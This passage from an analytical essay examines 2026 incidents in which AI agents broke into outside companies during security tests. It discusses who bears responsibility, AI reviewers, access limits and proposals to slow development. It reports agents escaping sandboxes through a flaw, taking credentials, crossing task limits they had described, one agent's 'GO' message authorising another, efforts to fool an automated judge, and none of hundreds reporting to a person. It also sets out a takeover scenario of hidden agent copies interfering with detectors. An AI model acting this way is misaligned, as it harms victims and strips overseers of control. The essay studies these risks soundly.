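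Few governments would object to the principle, partly because it leaves the difficult choices open. One is whether control means only the power to stop an agent or also requires knowing what it is doing. OpenAI could have ended its tests at any moment in July, so if the power to stop them is enough, it kept control until its agents had left programs running on other companies' machines. If control also requires knowing what the agents were doing, OpenAI had lost it weeks earlier.

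The word "people" is also vague, because human control of AI includes a criminal closely supervising a team of hacking agents and a state using agents to spy on its neighbours.

"Always" may be the hardest word to put into a treaty. Taken literally, it would cover every test inside every company. The intrusions of 2026 began in such tests, and existing laws are weakest there. Negotiators would have to decide how quickly a developer must be able to stop its agents, who may check that it can, and whether a failure that harms nobody counts as a breach. If a breach required harm, as it mostly does under SB 53, OpenAI's agents could have spent May and June on the internet without the company violating the treaty.

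## Whether the danger has moved and whether supervision can keep pace

Prosecutors look for the person who intended an attack. In every case so far, a person gave the agent its task, but in the 2026 intrusions the agents chose the victims. The table compares eight cases from earlier sections. Its time column gives whatever interval the parties published, which may be the length of the attack or outage, or the delay before anyone discovered it.

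| Case | Who chose the goal | Who chose the steps | Safeguards | Who noticed | How long it took | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French influence network, 2025 | The advertising agency | The agency, while Claude wrote the articles | On | Anthropic | Not published | At least 8,913 articles, most with little visible response |
| GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Mostly Claude, with people approving the main stages | On, but the group hid its purpose | Anthropic | Ten days of account bans after detection | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
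| ARTEX attacks, autumn 2026 | Criminals and state-backed groups | Mostly agents | None obvious in the models attackers preferred | Not stated | Under three hours to privileged access in some attacks | Data on about 67,000 people taken in South Korea alone |
| Planted AGENTS.md, October 2026 | An unknown outsider | The outsider | On | Forever Security | Stopped before any code ran | None known |
| Kiro, December 2025 | AWS engineers | Kiro | No second person's approval | Not stated | 13-hour outage | One service down in one region |
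| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS's team | The coding agent | Written rules, but no confirmation step | PocketOS, within a day | Nine seconds | Bookings missing until Railway recovered the data |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI set the test, and agents chose the victim | Agents | Product safeguards and monitors off | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days from the break-in until OpenAI connected it to its agents | Code run on 41 workers, with credentials and private code taken |
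| Claude security tests, 2026 | Anthropic set the tests, and Claude chose the victims | Claude | Hacking classifiers off, safety training on | Anthropic, from old records | Up to about seven months before discovery | Four organisations' systems entered |

In the influence, espionage and ARTEX cases, a person wanted to deceive or rob the victims. In the Hugging Face case, no person was seeking anything from the company, and the agents sought something from it only to pass a test.

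OpenAI and Anthropic were also slow to discover their agents' intrusions, although they were best placed to detect them. These eight cases are public because someone chose to disclose them, so the table can't show how common each kind of case is.

### The case for treating AI as a threat actor

Investigators often profile an intrusion with the Diamond Model, which links an adversary to its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victim. Bollinger and colleagues put an AI system in the adversary's place, which they believe nobody had formally done before. Their first profile is of a power-seeking agent that escapes from the place where it runs and acquires resources by itself. Their second, institutional compromise, is of an agent that stays where its owner put it but pursues its task beyond the limits the owner intended. They consider institutional compromise more urgent because agents can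 already do it, and they cite the Kiro outage as an example of an agent causing damage while working as designed.

When the profiles were published on 23 June 2026, there was no known, confirmed real-world case to test them on. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents were attacking from the internet. The July attack only partly fits the power-seeking profile. The agents escaped, collected credentials and worked from other people's computers, but as far as anyone knows they did it for a test score.

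The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed recommended one warning sign that fits much better, a mismatch between an attacker's skill and its goal, such as a highly sophisticated operation with a trivial purpose. In July, agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face to satisfy a judge that did not exist. Hugging Face could see the skill but not the goal. The mismatch became clear after OpenAI opened its records, so this sign may be more useful to developers than to victims.

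In its technical report, OpenAI drew the broader lesson that organisations "should no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations require continuous human direction". That lesson applies equally to an attack that a criminal starts and then leaves alone, so it doesn't by itself make the AI a threat actor.

The agents' changing aims are better evidence for that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials because the group might find them useful. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead, so an investigator looking for whoever ordered the action would find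 another AI agent.

### The case that the intrusions were testing accidents

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, dispute that OpenAI's models went rogue. They argue that the models followed people's instructions to find complicated ways through computer systems, and that OpenAI had not reliably enforced any boundaries. Like Singh, they think calling the models rogue shifts responsibility away from the people who ran the test. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, similarly calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would prefer to read about it in the dry style of a crash investigation.

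Later disclosures added support for this view. Meta announced in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes that incident, like Anthropic's, to configuration errors. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. According to Willison (2026), Irregular also ran that test and was involved in incidents the other developers disclosed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all four of Anthropic's cases came from tests by one partner, and calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. BTW Media adds that Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing an independent goal in the three cases it disclosed in July.

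People also appear to be the main attackers when victims are counted. Agents entered the systems of about ten outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack: Hugging Face, the Modal customer, and those in Anthropic's four cases, Meta's one and Google's three. This count excludes the other security scanners that ran Mythos 5's package. A single ARTEX attack led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations. Those attempts may not have succeeded, but people who use agents to carry out attacks have clearly reached many more victims.

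The accident view is weaker at explaining what the models did. A badly configured network doesn't explain why a model broke into a company once it was online, and the instructions to hack something explain only part of it. Woodward and Rogoyski also say such systems have no representation of what their operators intend, but the July transcripts contradict that. Wijk and colleagues quote agents that correctly described the limits of their task and then crossed them. OpenAI's agents also had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get out, so carelessness with the network only partly explains their escape.

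### Two dangers at once

The evidence suggests much more strongly that agents have added a new danger than that the danger has moved from people to agents. People carried out more attacks in the autumn of 2026, and they still picked the targets. In the same year, agents began to break into companies that nobody had told them to attack. A hospital now has to defend itself against criminals who use agents, and it also has some reason to worry that an honest company's agent might break in to get something from its servers.

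The remaining disagreement is about how far the behaviour extends beyond security tests. An intrusion by an agent doing ordinary office work, with the usual safeguards on and clear limits on its task, would be very hard to call a testing accident. A few such intrusions at different companies should persuade someone who now sees the behaviour as accidental. Anthropic has found milder out-of-scope actions in its internal use of Claude but has reported nothing that severe.

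Alternatively, the behaviour might nearly disappear once agents have solvable tasks, clear limits and an honest way to give up. OpenAI's finding that its product settings can reduce attacks more than a hundredfold is some evidence for this. If outside testers found the same for several developers' models, including when many agents could communicate, it would be reasonable to attribute the 2026 intrusions mainly to bad tests.

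### When people deploy highly autonomous agents

Human misuse and inadequate supervision would combine if someone deliberately released an agent that needed no further direction. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, call such systems highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, they define a HACCA as a system that can independently carry out operations that now require tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars.

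A shortage of skilled people has limited even large states' cyberattacks. Russia's became much cruder within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine, as it used up what its hackers had prepared. A HACCA would ease that shortage. An attacker could point one at all the banks or energy companies in a country and leave it to choose victims and attack them unsupervised.

Published tests suggest that models were still well short of this in mid-2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an official British and American assessment from July that used a simulated company network, an exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, in one of ten. If "tens of hackers" means 20 people, "several months" means three, and each person works 160 hours a month, a HACCA's operation would take 9,600 hours of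 skilled work, 480 times as much as the exercise.

But that gap may close quickly. According to the think tank's researchers, the testing company Irregular found that leading models solved almost none of its expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025, but about 60% by late autumn. The July attack showed that hundreds of agents can share one long operation, so no single agent has to work all 9,600 hours. Before that attack, the researchers wrote that they expected HACCAs to be possible by the end of the decade, an estimate that now looks cautious.

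States have reasons to want such weapons even if they are hard to control. Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that governments would aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services gives a state power over its rivals. A smaller country without nuclear weapons might also want an automated system that retaliates after an enemy has destroyed its government or cut it off from the internet. Such a system is useful only if it acts without orders, so its makers would leave out human supervision on purpose.

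Dubber and Lazar think a runaway cyber agent could do much more damage than a runaway drone, because software can copy itself and keep running, while a drone eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. The think tank's researchers describe several ways an operator could lose control: a design flaw could make the agent drift from its objective, an adversary could take it over, or several agents could interact in ways nobody predicted. An agent built to defeat other people's defences would be unusually well equipped to resist being switched off. It could then become "a threat actor in its own right", even though a person had released it.

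In Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI predicts that a model as capable as the one behind the July attack will become widely available without safeguards, and that criminals will tell it to make money "by any means necessary". Criminals could then do less planning, because an agent with that order might choose its own targets, such as a pension fund its owner had never heard of.

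Tracing such an attack would be difficult. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Defense One that investigators often recognise a country's hackers by their habits, which will help much less if everyone uses similar agents. In a letter on cyberdefence, OpenAI calls on AI companies to make agents' identities traceable. That could work for agents that run on a company's own service, but someone who downloads a model can leave the identity out.

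Attackers also have good reasons to stay involved. A spy agency wants particular secrets, and an extortion gang that accidentally shuts down a hospital may attract far more police attention than the ransom is worth. If attackers keep choosing their own victims even when their tools could do it for them, fears of unsupervised weapons will look exaggerated. A confirmed attack on a victim that an agent's owner had neither chosen nor wanted would show that human misuse and inadequate supervision had combined in a single attack.

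### What it would mean for supervision to keep pace

Supervision can improve every year and still fall behind. A simple estimate of the harm agents cause in a year is:

*H* = *N* × *d* × *m* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of actions agents take, *d* is the share that are dangerous, *m* is the share of dangerous actions that supervisors miss or stop too late, and *s* is the average harm each such action causes. Supervision keeps pace if it stops *H* from rising as agents become more common and more capable.

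Suppose a company runs ten times as many agents as it did last year. Better training has halved the share of actions that are dangerous, and a better reviewer has halved the share of those that it misses. Expected harm is still 2.5 times what it was (10 × 0.5 × 0.5), if each missed action does as much harm as before.

The average can hide a rare disaster. The formula also treats misses as unrelated, but in July they were related because agents shared what they learned. Still, the formula shows what the competing proposals are trying to change. AI reviewers lower *m*, limits on access mainly lower *s*, and slower development leaves more time to lower both before *N* grows. No developer has published all four figures over several years, so nobody can yet show that supervision is keeping pace at any company.

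### AI reviewers that improve along with agents

People can't read as fast as agents work. At one minute per action, a person would need about 37 eight-hour days to review what the agents did at Hugging Face. AI reviewers can check each action as it happens without getting tired, and developers can build them on newer, better models. An attack also takes many steps, so a reviewer that can end a session needs to recognise only one of them. In Anthropic's experiment, automatic review already stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

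The July attack provides little evidence of how well AI monitors work, because OpenAI had not turned its monitors on for the tests involved. It is better evidence of whether companies will use monitors everywhere they need to. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore overstates what happened when it argues that the attack tested the hope that friendly AI will protect people from rogue AI, and that the hope failed.

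The attack was a better test of whether agents will supervise one another without being told to. A few tried, and OpenAI describes some that took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. But hundreds joined the attack, and none told a person. A company therefore can't assume that a group of agents will include enough honest ones to stop the rest. The reviewer needs a separate role and must be able to contact a person.

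Relying on AI reviewers also raises the question of who checks them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to have AI systems do a growing share of the companies' safety work. Having people check everything those systems do would slow the work to a human pace, but if people stop checking, they may give the systems the power to take over. Human spot checks are a compromise, but they work only if the AI reviewers' mistakes are common or obvious enough to show up in a small sample.

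There is still little evidence that reviewers improve as fast as agents, because most published tests cover one reviewer at one time. A more convincing test would be repeated with each new generation of models, using agents that know about the reviewer and have a reason to evade it. If reviewers missed a larger share of actions with each generation, even when the newest models did the reviewing, supporters of this approach should stop relying on it as a main defence. A steadily falling share would give critics much less reason to think that agents will inevitably outpace reviewers.

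### Agents that outrun any reviewer

In the July attack, agents had an advantage in both speed and number. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the attack told Bloomberg the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. In *Import AI 471* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worries that AI systems are both much faster than people and better at coordinating. He was struck by the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, which human organisations find very hard to achieve.

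The claim about speed is well supported, but the agents' coordination was less impressive than Clark suggests. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. The agents also spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had not turned on. However, agents don't need to coordinate well to overwhelm a small security team.

Cotra makes the most worrying version of the argument in a retrospective from late August 2026, which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes at length. She writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The danger she has in mind begins inside an AI company:

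1. Agents keep a hidden group of copies running on the company's computers, which she calls a rogue deployment.
2. They interfere with the systems that are supposed to detect them.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group.
4. The company hands more of its work to those models, until the agents control how it develops its next ones.

Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by late February 2027. She said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the attack might be the clearest warning people ever get. The July agents tried to fool an automated judge but made little effort to hide from people. Agents that tried to hide from people might leave much less evidence.

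Cotra's "50%" describes how large a step toward a takeover the attack was, not a probability. Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, so the number mostly reflects how alarmed she was. The later steps are also much more speculative than the first. Each one gives the company another chance to notice, and agents that want a better test score have no obvious reason to spend months taking over a company. Cotra would reply that the agents' aims had already grown from single tasks to projects that outlasted individual agents, and that another jump of that size could give them a reason.

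Some of the most important evidence is missing. Wijk and colleagues did not examine what happened after 13 July, and agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who notes that the public evidence doesn't rule out a hidden deployment after that, although he doubts there was one. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the cluster, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Both steps make a surviving deployment less likely. An independent search of the records from those weeks would be more reassuring than the company's account.

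A controlled exercise would be more useful than waiting until February. Finding nothing by then would settle little, because nobody would expect to see a successful hidden deployment. Testers could ask agents to keep a copy of themselves running inside a sealed replica of a company's network while its security staff looked for it with their normal tools. If the staff reliably found every copy, even when they didn't know an exercise was under way, Cotra's first step would look much harder than she expects. If they repeatedly missed copies, people who trust current monitoring should change their minds.

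### Limits on access before better watching

An agent can't misuse a connection or password it doesn't have, however clever or fast it is, so access limits are the most dependable defence where companies can use them. Woodward and Rogoyski add that any organisation can contain agents on its own systems without owning an advanced model or understanding how one reasons. They think regulators have focused too much on which models companies may release and too little on how people run them.

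Basic security has stronger evidence behind it than any other proposal for countering both human misuse of AI and inadequately supervised agents. Closing one network route would have prevented Anthropic's intrusions, and the British authorities judged that basic security would have stopped nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks they saw in the autumn.

The main technical weakness is that agents can find flaws in the barriers, as OpenAI's did in July. In its technical report, OpenAI says least privilege and separation between systems are as vital as ever, but concludes that no single control is fully reliable. It recommends several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat them all. Two barriers that each fail one time in 100 would both fail one time in 10,000 if the failures were independent. But if both depend on the same software, one flaw can open both.

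Access limits also conflict with what people want from agents, since a personal assistant that can't read email or send messages is of little use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, imagines the July attack happening through email, Slack and shared documents instead of the software store, and among people's personal agents instead of OpenAI's test agents. He thinks this would provide everything needed for a computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next by itself. Even if each agent were in its own sandbox, it could pass something harmful to the others through a channel its owner had deliberately opened.

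Whether limiting agents matters more than watching them therefore depends on how most harm happens. If future incidents mostly involve access that the agent's task did not require, as at PocketOS, companies should prioritize tighter limits. If agents mostly do harm with access they need, or keep escaping from sandboxes that independent experts had checked, the case for watching them is much stronger. Companies could find out by recording, for every incident, whether the agent could have done its job without the access it misused.

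### Slowing development until supervision improves

Tests, rules and trained staff take time to develop, and faster computers don't speed up negotiations between governments. If agents improve every few months and the institutions that supervise them need years to adapt, slowing the agents' development may be the only way to close the gap. After the July attack, Yoshua Bengio warned that the current course would probably bring more autonomous cyberattacks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control*. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution" to these problems, and that more time would let companies solve them before building much more capable systems.

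On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the first signatures, and the statement had nearly 1,400 by the end of August. The signers included Anthropic head Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

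The signers asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the world may need more time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI endorsed this as a company.

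Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 1 if both race. A company that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Each company then does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down.

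A penalty for racing changes the result if it lowers a company's payoff by more than 1. Racing alone would then bring less than 3, and racing together less than 0, so each company would do better to slow down. But a penalty works only if someone can tell who is racing, so the signers want to have the tools for detecting it before they need them.

Real companies have somewhat more freedom to slow down than this. OpenAI paused some of its training on its own in August and again in September, even though this hindered its research. But each pause lasted only about two weeks, and a company may be much less willing to wait a year while its rivals catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that developers may have to slow down to give society time to strengthen its defences.

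Some investors dismissed the statement as an attempt by leading companies to get rules that would protect them from competitors. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed it, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he simply agrees with it and believes the signers he knows are sincere. That answers the charge of bad faith, but sincere people can still support a rule that helps their employers. The better test is whether the eventual rules would restrict the largest companies at least as much as small ones.

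Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem. Willison (2026) notes that other technologists signed a letter defending them in the same period. A slowdown at the leading companies can't recall the models people already have, and attackers relied heavily on such models in the autumn. A slowdown would therefore do more to limit unrequested actions by the newest agents than to stop criminals who use older models. It could still help against criminals by delaying the next generation of open models, if those depend on the leading companies' discoveries, and by giving software makers more time to repair flaws.

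A pause also does little good unless people use it well. During part of its August pause, OpenAI had people and models attack its research systems and found weaknesses it could fix, which is some evidence that time helps. If longer pauses did not measurably reduce missed dangerous actions or escapes, supporters of slowing down should conclude that supervision lacked something other than time. Opponents should reconsider if a serious intrusion occurred at a company running all its recommended safeguards, because that company would have no ready-made improvement left to make.
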